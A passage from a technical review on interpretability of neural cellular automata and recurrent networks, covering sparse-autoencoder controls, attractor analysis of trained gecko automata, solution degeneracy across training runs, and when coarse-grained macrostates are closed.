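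The obvious control is to skip the SAE and apply PCA to the average of the 17 raw channels in each frame. If this produces an equally clean cycle, the sparse features didn't help recover it. If the two routes overlap in the raw averages but not in the averaged features, the SAE preserves useful information that the simpler method loses.

This is possible because the encoder isn't linear. Suppose a hidden channel is +1 in half the cells of one frame and −1 in the other half, while in a second frame it is 0 everywhere. The raw average is 0 in both frames. An SAE with one feature for positive values and one for negative values gives averages of 0.5 and 0.5 in the first frame, and 0 and 0 in the second. Averaged features can therefore work like a histogram of how many cells are in each kind of state.

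Even then, other methods might produce the histogram without a sparse dictionary. One could group the original cell states into clusters and count the cells in each cluster in each frame. Stovold and colleagues say that one such method, a Gaussian mixture model, works reasonably well on their data, though the results are somewhat less clear. One could also average the two-number codes from the dense autoencoder, to separate the effect of averaging from that of sparsity.

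Korznikov and colleagues suggest a further control: fix part of the SAE at random values and train only the rest. On language-model activations, these partly random SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. If a partly random SAE also recovers the gecko's cycle, the cycle is no evidence that the trained features describe anything real about the cells.

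The result shows that cell-level data are enough to recover the cycle, even without the cells' positions. We think "reconciled" overstates this, since a reader might expect an account of how the cells produce the cycle. Shuffling the living cells leaves z̄ unchanged, so z̄ cannot contain the arrangement that makes the pattern a gecko. Testing whether a feature affects the automaton's behaviour would require changing that feature. For example, one could add a feature typical of blue geckos to a few cells of a green one, let the automaton run, and see whether the whole gecko turns blue.

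### The same procedure on two other automata

Stovold and colleagues repeated the procedure on two other NCAs. One makes an interlaced texture, and its training target is the general look of a sample image instead of its exact pixels. The other is the Haeckel model, which Mordvintsev and Niklasson published in 2024 and whose patterns are less regular. The results were very different:

| Automaton | Channels | SAE features in use | How Stovold and colleagues read the result |
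|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and green gecko | 17 | About 109 | Enough spare channels for features that combine in different ways |
| Interlaced texture | 12 | 12 | No spare channels, so the SAE just finds the channels again |
| Haeckel model | 24 | 2, both related to colour | Spare channels hold redundant copies of colour information |

They call this a channel-budget effect, a conjecture based on three automata that differ in their targets and training as well as in their number of channels. The number of channels cannot be the whole explanation, because the count of features rises from 12 at 12 channels to about 109 at 17, then falls to 2 at 24. On their account, the count depends on how many channels an automaton has compared with how many it needs, but they have no separate measure of the need.

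The texture result is also in some tension with other evidence. *Neural Cellular Automata Model of Pattern Formation* (Niklasson, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2021) describes texture models with 12 channels, three visible and nine hidden, and reports "almost certainly redundancy and correlation" between the hidden ones. Stovold and colleagues themselves conclude that the texture's cell states probably lie on a torus, a surface that two angles can describe. If so, the states do have a short description, and the SAE missed it because a torus can curve through all 12 dimensions. The finding of "no compression" would then apply only to compression into a few sparse features.

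The Haeckel result could be an artefact of the penalty. Two features can only describe states that lie close to a plane, and it would be surprising if the states of a complicated 24-channel pattern did. A strong penalty can reduce an SAE to two features even when that leaves large reconstruction errors. Stovold and colleagues report a reconstruction error for the gecko but not for the other two models, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

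Using the same λ for all three would not make the comparison fair, because the effect of λ depends on the size of the channel values. If one automaton's values are ten times as large as another's, its squared errors are 100 times as large but its penalty is only ten times as large. The penalty then has a tenth of the influence relative to the error, so more features will tend to remain. A better test of the conjecture would train the same gecko with 12, 17, 24 and 32 channels, rescale the states to a common size, and compare the number of features at equal reconstruction error.

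### Hidden and readout channels in a digit classifier

One can also compare the channels that are scored during training with those that are not, which doesn't require training another network to interpret the cells. *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels* (Guichard and Nichele, 2026) makes this comparison for an NCA that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 images. Each cell has 16 channels. One holds the brightness of the image at that point, ten are readout channels, one for each digit, and five are hidden. Every cell should end up with a high value in the readout channel for the correct digit, so that the whole grid agrees on the answer.

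Their measure is spatial variance. For one channel of one image at step t, it is

(1/HW) · Σ (x_hw − μ)²

where H and W are the height and width of the grid, x_hw is the channel's value in one cell and μ is its average over the grid. They average this over many images, separately for the readout channels and the hidden ones. A channel with the same value everywhere has a variance of 0. One that is 0 in half the cells and 1 in the other half has a variance of 0.25.

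The variance of the hidden channels rose quickly and then levelled off, while the variance of the readout channels stayed near zero. Guichard and Nichele conclude that the hidden channels absorb the complexity of the digit's shape, which lets the readout channels converge on a single answer. In their pictures, one hidden channel seems to mark edges and another seems to mark where strokes cross.

As in the gecko, a simple result accompanies complicated cell states, but part of this contrast follows directly from the training. If every cell of an image has the same target, perfect training would reduce the readout variance to zero, while the loss does not require the hidden channels to be uniform. Agreement is still difficult to reach, because each cell sees only its neighbours. In an earlier digit classifier, from *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020), all the cells agreed on a label for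 only 66% of digits after 200 steps. Changing the loss and adding noise during training raised this to 88%.

Spatial variance also has limits as a measure of complexity:

- It ignores arrangement. A smooth gradient and random noise can have the same variance, so the claim about edges and crossings rests on the pictures.
- It depends on scale. Training holds the readout values near 0 and 1 but puts no such limit on the hidden ones. Multiplying a hidden channel by 10, and adjusting the weights to compensate, would multiply its variance by 100 without changing what the automaton does.
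- It cannot tell agreement from silence. Readout channels that are all still at zero have no variance either, so a low value early in the run doesn't mean that the cells have reached a decision.

There is better evidence that the hidden channels carry useful information. Guichard and Nichele copied the hidden channels of a fully trained automaton into a second one that had seen only a few examples of each digit. With these channels available in both training and testing, the second automaton did far better than the other models they compared. It also did well on all ten digits when the first automaton had trained only on 0 to 5, so the channels must contain something more general than a label for each known digit. But the first automaton may use the channels differently from how the second learned to use them.

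Guichard and Nichele also argue that each hidden channel has a specialised role, because the average cosine similarity between pairs of channels approaches zero. Cosine similarity is 1 for two channels with the same pattern, −1 for exact opposites and 0 for patterns at right angles. Channels can be highly redundant even when the average is zero. If two of the five channels were identical, two others were exact opposites and every remaining pair had a similarity of 0, the average would be (1 − 1)/10 = 0, but two of the five channels would be redundant. The values for individual pairs are therefore more informative than the average. Even a pair at right angles could have closely related roles, since one channel may be a nonlinear function of the other.

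The channel analysis covers one fully trained automaton and one that received its hidden channels, both working on small black-and-white digits. Guichard and Nichele say they don't yet know whether the findings extend to larger colour images, and they leave the role of each hidden channel to future research.

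## Why training on a global target leaves the local mechanism complicated

Stovold and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two scales to training. The loss compares whole pictures, so training produces simple behaviour at that scale. All the changes happen in single cells, and nothing in the loss requires those changes to be simple. They add that the microscopic analysis involves far more data. The extra data makes persistent homology harder to compute, but that would be true even if the mechanism were simple, so the explanation depends mainly on the loss.

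The argument is that the loss depends only on the visible channels of the grid, so nothing in training rewards computations that a person could read. Many update rules and hidden states produce the same picture, so a simple picture tells us little about the rule behind it. That rule will usually be one complicated solution among many. Each of these claims is open to an objection, and the conclusion needs more support than the other claims give it.

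### What the loss leaves free

The gecko picture sets a target for four numbers in each of its 1,600 cells, so 6,400 of the state's 25,600 numbers have a target and the other 19,200 have none. Kvalsund and Stovold conclude that infinitely many trajectories and attractors are possible in this free part of the state, and that a well-performing automaton may learn one or several of them.

The loss also scores only the last step of a run, so the earlier states can be anything that leads to the same final state. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) mentions a small example from recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at every step. If training scores only the endpoint, the hidden activity may stay the same throughout or flip its sign at every step. For instance, if the state is one number that the rule multiplies by w at each step, both w = 1 and w = −1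 bring back the starting value after 64 steps. The random length of the runs in NCA training removes this particular freedom, because w = −1 gives the wrong sign after 65 steps.

However, the hidden channels are more constrained than the count of 19,200 suggests, because their values affect the visible channels at the next step. Training from a pool of stored states also requires the picture to last far longer than a single run, so a hidden channel that drifted would eventually spoil the colours unless the rule ignored the drift. The loss averages the errors of individual cells, each with its own target colour, so it is not strictly global. The task is global because a cell starts with no information about its position in the gecko and can get it only through its neighbours. Training therefore forces the cells to exchange information but does not specify how they do it.

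When Stovold and colleagues put more than one gecko on the same grid, each gecko behaved as before, but their methods began to work less well on the whole grid. If each gecko can be green or blue, two geckos have four possible combinations and ten have 1,024. A single gecko, which is what the training target showed, is easier to describe than the whole grid, and this supports the link between simplicity and the target.

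### Small networks and readable networks

The update function of an NCA is tiny by current standards, so it might be readable even if training doesn't reward readability. *Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata* (Richardson, Antal and colleagues, 2023) uses a single hidden layer on the grounds that smaller models are easier to interpret, and keeps the perception filters fixed because learned filters would make the result harder to read. The filters estimate familiar quantities, such as the slope of a channel or the difference between a cell and its surroundings. Each update then has the form of one step in numerically solving a differential equation, and the trained network stands in for the unknown part of that equation.

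They also trained their automata on a purely artificial task, which was to turn a picture of a space invader into a microbe and then into a rooster, and then keep the rooster stable. Nobody knew beforehand whether a local rule could do this. A network of this kind with 16 channels, all five of their filters and 64 hidden units has 80 × 64 + 64 × 16 = 6,144 weights.

A network this small can be printed in full but may still be too complicated to understand. A hidden unit that replaces negative values with zero is either on or off, and each combination of units switched on gives the cell a different linear rule. Twenty such units allow about a million combinations. Kvalsund and Stovold write that attempts to express NCAs as differential equations have led to equations too complex to analyse. But the cells of a finished gecko may use very few of the possible combinations. Counting the ones they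 use would directly show how much a small network makes the rule easier to understand.

### Different rules and rewritten rules

Richardson and colleagues point out that several cellular automaton rules can lead to similar large-scale behaviour, so inferring a rule from the behaviour is much harder than running a rule and observing the result.

Some of this variety is only a matter of notation. Any invertible mixing of an NCA's 12 hidden channels, like shuffling them, leaves the picture at every step unchanged if one adjusts the seed cell and the weights that read and write those channels to match. For example, one can replace two channels with their sum and their difference. This works because the NCA applies the same filters to every channel and its network begins and ends with a linear operation. There is therefore no more reason to treat hidden channel 7 as a meaningful quantity than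 some blend of channels 7 and 9.

This is a good reason to distrust channel-by-channel explanations. But all these automata do the same thing in different coordinates, so they aren't evidence of many mechanisms. That evidence would have to come from automata that reach the same picture in different ways.

Even if many solutions fit the target, training won't necessarily find a complicated one. Most of the solutions that fit are complicated, because there are more long descriptions than short ones, but training doesn't pick among them at random. The architecture rules out most functions, and gradient descent starts from particular weights and moves downhill. We need experiments to learn what kind of solution it tends to reach, most obviously by training the same system several times.

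### Three geckos with different starting weights

Kvalsund and Stovold's three geckos, which differ only in their random seed, all keep their shape and recover it after heavy damage. Kvalsund and Stovold first let each gecko run for 2,000 to 4,000 steps to find out what it settles into. In the run they plot, the picture is finished by step 60, but the full state keeps drifting until about step 1,000.

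They then estimated Lyapunov exponents beyond the largest one. A system has as many exponents as it has dimensions. To estimate the first ten, one nudges the state in ten perpendicular directions, runs the system for a step, and records how much each nudge has grown or shrunk. One then resets the nudges to their original length and to right angles, repeats the process thousands of times, and averages the logarithms of the growth factors. An exponent of zero usually comes from a nudge along the path of a steady motion, which puts the state slightly ahead of where it would have been and leaves it there. By the standard reading, a fixed point has only negative exponents, a cycle has one zero, and a torus with k independent rhythms has k zeros.

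Their second tool was the Fourier spectrum, which breaks a recording into waves and shows how strong each frequency is. A cycle has one base frequency and whole multiples of it, called harmonics. A torus has several base frequencies, along with sums and differences of their multiples. Chaos spreads the power over a broad range of frequencies.

| Gecko | Largest exponents | Frequencies | Likely attractor | Components for 95% of unscaled variance |
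|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, −0.002, then −0.007 | One clear peak | Cycle | 2 |
| 2 | −0.005 twice, then −0.007 twice | 23 peaks, reduced to 4 base frequencies | 4-torus | 12 |
| 3 | −0.009, then −0.014 | 84 peaks, reduced to 3 base frequencies | 3-torus | 17 |

The two tools agree only for the first gecko. The second and third have no exponent of exactly zero, which would normally suggest fixed points. To test whether their motion was slowly dying out, Kvalsund and Stovold ran both for 60,000 steps and summed the states' distances from the attractor's centre every 2,000 steps. The total stayed near 726 for gecko 2 and 344 for gecko 3, varying by less than one with no downward trend. This is a strong check, since motion that shrank at a rate of 0.005 per step would fall to about 1/22,000 of its size in 2,000 steps. Kvalsund and Stovold attribute the missing zeros to numerical error, and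 their method is imprecise, giving 1.005 for the Lorenz system's exponent of 0.906.

Another explanation is possible because an NCA moves in whole steps, whereas the link between steady motion and a zero exponent comes from continuous-time systems. For example, if an automaton repeats after exactly 300 steps, a state slightly ahead of the cycle can fall back to the nearest of its 300 points. All the exponents are then negative even though the motion never stops. Geckos 2 and 3 could be on such long cycles, and searching their recordings for an exact repeat would help show whether they are.

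The number of rhythms is uncertain too. The four base frequencies of gecko 2 are 0.0126, 0.0141, 0.0422 and 0.0760. The third is three times the second to within rounding, so a slightly looser tolerance would count it as a harmonic and reclassify the 4-torus as a 3-torus. Kvalsund and Stovold acknowledge that one has to choose a tolerance, and that a torus requires frequencies with irrational ratios, which a computer cannot easily confirm. They found the three frequencies of gecko 3 somewhat unexpected, because its exponents show no sharp drop after the third. They also suggest that geckos 2 and 3 may have strange non-chaotic attractors, which are fractal but lack chaos's sensitivity to initial conditions. The evidence for continuing motion is good, but the labels "4-torus" and "3-torus" are provisional.

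More training does not seem to remove the motion. In gecko 3, an oscillation had appeared by epoch 2,000 and was still there at epoch 8,000.

Geckos 1 and 3 returned to their original attractors after small nudges, but after large circular cuts some runs ended in a second mode. For gecko 1, this was another cycle, centred 0.6 away from the first, whereas a run that did return ended within 0.0009 of the original. Gecko 3's second mode was a wavy cycle, different in shape from the original and 1.7 away from it, and the runs that reached it finished within 0.004 of one another. Kvalsund and Stovold suspect that there are separate attractors, perhaps a whole set of them, but do not rule out some stable motion within the original basin.

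In every case, the picture was a green gecko again. If a distance of 0.6 is spread equally over 25,600 numbers, each number differs by 0.6/160, or about 0.004, which is roughly one step of brightness on an ordinary screen. "One stable gecko" is therefore a simple description only at the resolution of the picture. At full precision, the same target led to three attractors with different shapes, and at least two of the automata can end up in a different state after damage.

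This supports the claim that the target doesn't determine the hidden state, but it is weaker evidence about the local mechanism. Gecko 1's attractor is only about 0.016 across, and the motion that remains after growth may be unrelated to how the cells built the legs and tail. Three automata could grow a gecko through the same signals and still end up with different residual motions. Gecko 1 also counts against the word "usually" in the argument, because a cycle that lies in a plane isn't complicated. Three automata, all run without random updates, can't show how common such simple cases are.

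### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Researchers have trained recurrent neural networks many more times on the same task, and have studied the results with a method from David Sussillo and Omri Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2013). The state h of such a network follows from its previous state and the current input x, so h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)). One holds the input constant at x* and measures how far a state would move in one step:

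q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x*) − h‖²

The next step is to start from states that the network visits during its task and adjust h to minimize q, keeping the weights fixed. If q reaches zero, h is a fixed point, which may be stable or unstable. If q is very small but not zero, h is a slow point, where the state changes slowly.

Near such a point h*, a linear rule approximates the network:

h(t) ≈ h* + J · (h(t−1) − h*)

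Each entry of the matrix J is the rate at which one component of the next state changes with one component of the present state. The eigenvalues of J show how small displacements grow or shrink. An eigenvalue of 0.5 halves a displacement at every step, and an eigenvalue of 1.1 makes it grow. An eigenvalue of 0.99 preserves 37% of it after 100 steps, which is useful for memory.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is favourable. They found slow points that lie roughly along a line. Positive words push the network's state one way along the line, negative words push it the other way, and between such words it stays roughly where it is, so its position is a running score of how favourable the review is so far. This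 short explanation describes the state of a whole network with many weights, but it doesn't explain what any single unit does.

To test how far such explanations depend on the particular network, the same group trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with four architectures and 30 random seeds per configuration (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*). One task was to remember the last signal, +1 or −1, on each of three inputs. A typical network had eight stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube, one for each possible combination of signals, and unstable ones between them that directed the state to the correct corner.

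To compare these layouts, they started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The resulting maps of transitions were very similar across architectures, but the geometry of the activity was not. Even after the best linear alignment, networks clustered by architecture and activation function. In one comparison, an untrained network resembled a trained one more closely than two trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other.

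The agreement on layout is slightly weaker than it looks, because the comparison for the memory task left out networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one, which were less than 10% of the total. In another task, which required adding up a noisy signal, all the networks followed essentially the same strategy, but the plain ones held the sum in a single mode with an eigenvalue near 1, while more elaborate architectures spread it over many modes.

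Later work again found both similarities and differences among trained networks. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), all the networks trained to remember a position on a circle stored it on a surface in their state space where the state changes slowly. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports more varied solutions, which fell into a handful of types for each task. Differences that were hard to see in ordinary use appeared when the networks had to extrapolate.

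### What narrows the range of solutions

If the loss leaves the mechanism open because it scores so little of what the network does, a loss that scores more should allow fewer mechanisms. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this and related ideas on 3,400 networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. "Degeneracy" means that networks with the same performance have different solutions, and they measured it in three ways. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next state, then compared the rules after rotating them to match as closely as possible. For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' weight matrices after reordering the units to make that distance as small as possible. For behaviour, they measured how much error varied across networks when a task lasted longer than in training.

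| As this increases | Dynamics become | Weights become | Behaviour becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | More different | More alike |
| Feature learning (how far training reshapes the network's initial random features) | More alike | More different | More different |
| Network size, with feature learning held constant | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

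In the original task, a network receives two pulses and reports only which is larger. When Huang and colleagues also scored networks on reporting how much larger it was, the networks developed additional line attractors and their dynamics became more alike. A more demanding target therefore does constrain more of the mechanism, as the argument predicts. The penalties bear on the claim about legibility. They favour sparse or low-rank weights, which are simpler but not necessarily readable, and networks trained with these penalties agreed more with one another at every level.

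The first row of the table comes closest to the contrast between global behaviour and local mechanism. With a harder task, networks converge on the same dynamics while their weights move further apart. Part of this increase in distance may come from how it is measured. Harder tasks change the weights more, and doubling every weight in two networks doubles the distance between them without making them any less similar in kind. The measure also allows for reordered units but not for reversed signs. In the networks used here, flipping the sign of a unit along with all the weights into and out of it leaves the output unchanged, but the measure counts the original and flipped networks as different.

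Huang and colleagues found that larger networks reached more similar solutions when they held the strength of feature learning constant. Based on the training target alone, we would expect the opposite, because more weights give a network more ways to meet the same target. They needed to control for feature learning because making a standard network larger also weakens it, which tends to make dynamics more varied.

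One part of a mechanism can also vary between training runs while another stays much the same. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks learned to switch between four rhythms named after brain rhythms. Across training runs, the group of units behind the theta rhythm stayed largely separate from the rest, but the way the other three rhythms shared units varied, as did the small-scale mechanism of switching. The paper suggests that the task constrains theta more tightly than the other rhythms.

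### A simple solution spread over many weights

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, give the most direct evidence that training does not sample solutions at random. For each of three tasks, they trained 40 ordinary networks, with ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales. On the task of adding up one of two noisy signals, all 40 networks learned the same solution, based on lines of slow points.

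Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks with an extra penalty if their activity could predict that of an ordinary network, excluding the activity that the output requires. The resulting networks solved the tasks by keeping information in oscillations rather than relying on stable fixed points or slow lines. Most did slightly worse under normal conditions, but some did better with heavy noise. Complicated alternatives therefore exist, but ordinary training did not produce them.

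The two researchers study a case simple enough for algebra in Qian and Pehlevan (2026), *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*. A network of N units receives a brief pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay τ. Here W holds the connections between units, b the input weights and c the output weights, with c of length 1. Only the output at time τ matters, so the whole task comes down to one equation:

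cᵀ e^((W − I)τ) b = 1

With 100 units, W and b contain 10,100 numbers, and this single condition leaves an enormous range of solutions. Yet gradient descent from small initial weights, under some assumptions, finds something close to the simplest one:

W = α c cᵀ

Such a network stores the pulse as activity along the direction c, where it decays at the rate 1 − α. If α = 0.9 and τ = 5, for example, the activity falls to e^(−0.5), or 61%, of its initial value, and input weights of length 1.65 make up for the loss. Without connections between units, the input weights would need a length of e⁵, or 148.

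Gradient descent can lead to a solution that is simple for the network as a whole but whose parts mean little on their own. Suppose every entry of c is 0.1 or −0.1. Then all 10,000 connections have strength 0.009 and differ only in sign. Each unit carries 1% of the memory, and the signs of the connections look random until one finds the direction c.

Simple activity can still come from a complicated mechanism. When Qian and Pehlevan searched for networks that use as little activity as possible, they found ones that pass the pulse through a long series of directions and amplify it just before the deadline. As they penalized activity more heavily, the number of directions in the weights grew steadily, but the effective dimension of the activity stayed low. The directions with the most variance were also not the ones that most influenced the output. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it would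 make these networks look simple and miss much of what drives them. The same could be true of a gecko whose states lie near a plane.

A global training target therefore leaves much of the local mechanism undetermined, but this alone does not make the mechanism complicated. In recurrent networks, other influences determine much of what the target leaves open, and they often favour a simple arrangement of the whole state. How that arrangement is divided among the parts remains largely arbitrary. These results may not fully apply to NCAs, which cannot store a memory along an arbitrary direction because their cells all share one rule and receive input only from neighbours. The results also concern systems that learn from a desired output, not automata that learn from examples of a known local process.

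### Several circuits in one network

Mechanistic explanations can vary within a single network as well as between networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and listed all the candidate explanations of each. They found that several circuits, meaning parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, could account for the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations.

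A network of four units shows how this can happen. Its task is to report whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Two formulas that use ReLU give the right answer:

ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The first pair of units counts the inputs that are 1 and cancels the result if both are. The second pair measures the difference between the inputs. Suppose the network computes both, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5. The total is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Either pair is then a complete circuit for the task, and each supports a different explanation of how the network works. Removing one pair doesn't show which explanation is right, because the remaining pair still gives 1 or 0 and the network answers correctly in every case.

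## When a coarse description predicts its own future

If several circuits or update rules can produce the same global behaviour, it helps to describe that behaviour in a way that does not depend on which one produces it. "Each signal switches the gecko to the other colour" is such a description. It works if the present macrostate and the signal are enough to predict the next macrostate. Shalizi and Moore want a good macrostate to have this property, called closure.

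### Exact closure

Let F be the update rule for microstates and p the coarse-graining. The macrostate is closed if there is a macro-rule G such that, for every microstate x,

p(F(x)) = G(p(x))

Updating the microstate and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then applying G. Such a G exists only if any two microstates with the same macrostate lead to the same next macrostate. If even one pair breaks this condition, G would have to map one macrostate to two different next macrostates, which no function can do.

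For example, suppose a state is a pair of numbers (a, b), and F maps it to (a + b, 2b). A macrostate that keeps only b is closed, because G doubles b. A macrostate that keeps only a is not closed, because (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same a, but their next values of a are 1 and 6.

Stovold's early automaton produced greens that looked alike, but only one of them responded to signals. Its picture was therefore not a closed macrostate, because the picture alone was not enough to predict what it would do next. Further training made the picture a better predictor, even though the description still left out the hidden channels.

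### Closure when the next state is random

If the update rule is random, closure is a condition on probabilities. For example, we can group the states of a four-state system into two pairs, A (states 1 and 2) and B (states 3 and 4). Each row below gives the chances of moving from one state to each of the others.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
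| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

States 1 and 2 behave differently, but both have a 0.8 chance of staying in A. States 3 and 4 both have a 0.3 chance of moving to A. The macro-rule therefore has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), and knowing the exact state would not improve a forecast of the next pair. Mathematicians call such a system lumpable.

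If the second row becomes (0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0), state 2 stays in A with probability 0.6 while state 1 still stays with probability 0.8, so closure fails. The macrostate's past now helps predict its future. A long stay in B suggests that the system is in state 4, because from state 3 it tends to leave B or move to state 4. From state 4, the system enters A through state 2 twice as often as through state 1, so its chance of then staying in A for another step is about 0.67. From state 3, it always enters A through state 1 and then stays with probability 0.8.

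Under strong lumpability, closure holds for any starting probabilities of the microstates, while under weak lumpability it holds only for particular ones. In the weak case, a disturbance that changes the relative probabilities of the microstates within a macrostate can therefore break closure.

### Adding variables until the description closes

A macrostate that is not closed may become closed with a few more variables. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, give an example where the system is a network's weights as they change during training. The smallest case has two weights, a and w, and the network is trained to make its output, aw, equal 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but the output starts to rise at a rate of 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, so knowing the output alone is not enough to predict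 its future. Adding a² + w² closes the description, but it then uses two numbers to describe two weights.

Wang and colleagues also studied a larger network, with 240 hidden units, 720 parameters and three training inputs. They grouped the units by which inputs switched them on, and kept five averages for each of the three groups. These 15 numbers, used instead of all 720 parameters, predicted the outputs throughout a short stretch of training with an error of about 10⁻¹³. The result is exact only while no unit switches on or off for any of the three inputs.

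The size of the reduction also depends on which inputs the description must cover. Wang and colleagues show that a smooth, exact macrostate that reproduces the network's output for every possible input, not just the three, would typically need at least two numbers per hidden unit, or 480 in all.

### Approximate closure and attractors

Most useful macrostates are only nearly closed. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) measures how far they are from closed with a "defect" and distinguishes two kinds. The first is the error in predicting the next macrostate from the present one, and the second is the error in using the macrostate to stand in for the microstates it summarises. A macrostate that is always the same has no error of the first kind but usually a large one of the second.

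In the altered four-state system, one could give pair A the compromise row (0.7, 0.3), which is wrong by 0.1 for each of its two states. Such errors need not build up. The rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) differ by 0.4, so each step shrinks the existing error in the probabilities to at most 0.4 of its size and adds at most 0.1 of new error. The total error therefore never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. If the macro-rule were chaotic, small errors would grow.

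Attractors help because nearby trajectories lose their differences as they approach. Suppose the rule is

u(t+1) = 0.9·u(t) + v(t)

v(t+1) = 0.5·v(t)

and the macrostate keeps only u. At first it is not closed, since v affects the next value of u. But v halves at every step, and after ten steps less than a thousandth of it is left. From then on, "multiply u by 0.9" is almost exactly right. The discarded variable need not go to zero. It is enough if it settles at a value that u determines.

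This is probably why two colours can describe an undamaged gecko. Its hidden channels hold thousands of numbers, but once the gecko has settled, those numbers are almost the same whenever it is green. Knowing that it is green therefore nearly determines the microstate as well as the picture.

Contraction helps only within a basin of attraction. Two microstates with the same macrostate will move apart if they lie on opposite sides of a basin boundary. For example, the damaged blue gecko regrew as a green one, so knowing that a damaged gecko was blue may not be enough to tell which basin it is in. The system must also settle quickly compared with the behaviour we want to predict, and the damaged gecko that kept receiving signals did not settle in time.

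### Predicting the average of up to ten million chaotic units

Borra and Baldovin (2020) tested how few numbers can predict the average of a very large chaotic system. Their system is not itself trained, but they trained a network to find its macro-rule. It has N units, each holding a number y between 0 and 1, and each unit follows

y_i(t+1) = 0.7·f(y_i(t)) + 0.3·(average of f over all N units)

The function f is a "tent" that rises with a constant slope of 1.7 until y = ½ and then falls with a constant slope of −1.7. Although the shared average pulls the units together, a tiny difference between two of them still grows by a factor of 0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19 per step, which makes the units chaotic.

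The macrostate is the average of all the y values. If the units were independent, the average of ten million of them would hardly move. Because they partly synchronise, the average keeps changing. It nearly returns to its earlier value every four steps, so Borra and Baldovin recorded only every fourth value. In large systems, the recorded average rises and falls about once every 100 values.

They first tried to predict the next value from the present value and its latest change, as one might predict a pendulum's motion from its position and speed. They divided the possible pairs into a 50 × 50 table and made a histogram of what happened next for each cell. Some histograms had two separate peaks, one for an increase and one for a decrease. This indicates a failure of closure, because the same macrostate could lead to either.

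They then trained a neural network, with two hidden layers of 300 units, on up to two million recorded values. The network received the last n values of the average, with no information about the system's individual units, and returned probabilities for the next change. They tried systems of 10,000 to ten million units.

| Past values supplied | What the network's own simulated series reproduced |
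|---|---|
| 2 | The main oscillation in systems of a million units or more, but not the slow fluctuations |
| 6 | The slow fluctuations and the main frequencies, in systems of 100,000 units or more |
| About 10 | All frequencies, at every system size |

Forecasts stopped improving beyond about ten values, and this number was much the same for 10,000 units as for ten million. Forecasting the average therefore takes at most about ten variables. The network did almost as well with three of the last six values (the latest, the one before it and the oldest) as with all six, and Borra and Baldovin conclude that the effective dimension is close to 3.

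The reduction is very large. Borra and Baldovin say that the dimension of the microscopic attractor typically grows in proportion to N. Their figure of ten million for a run with a million units must be wrong, because an attractor cannot have more dimensions than the system has variables. In their largest system, the dimension could be close to ten million.

The network treated whatever the ten values could not predict as noise. Nothing in the system is random, so this noise is the effect of millions of individual values that the average does not reveal. A second network, which gave a single forecast instead of probabilities, always did worse. It damped the slow fluctuations, and for 10,000 units its forecast settled into a single frequency. For a million units it did well at large scales, because the noise shrinks as the system grows. The macrostate is therefore closed only statistically.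 It predicts the probabilities of what comes next, at the precision and with the amount of data that Borra and Baldovin used.

A failed forecast is hard to interpret because the macrostate may lack a variable or the network may just have learned badly. A successful forecast shows that the chosen variables are sufficient, though perhaps not that all of them are necessary.

### Closed levels as software

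Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, propose that a closed macrostate relates to its microstates as software does to hardware. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on a and b and not on the state of particular electrons. They define three ways in which a macroscopic process Z can be self-contained relative to a microscopic process X:

- Informational closure: the past of X predicts the future of Z no better than the past of Z does.
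- Causal closure: group all the histories of X that imply the same future for Z, then do the same with the histories of Z. The two sets of groups match one to one.
- Computational closure: group each process's histories by the future they imply for that same process. The groups for Z are then a coarse-graining of the groups for X.

The groups are the causal states that Shalizi and Moore use to measure complexity. Rosas and colleagues prove that the first two kinds of closure are equivalent. If Z depends only on the present state of X, these two also imply the third, computational closure, but it does not imply them. Computational closure may rest on weak lumpability, and so depend on particular starting probabilities, while the other two correspond to strong lumpability of the causal states.

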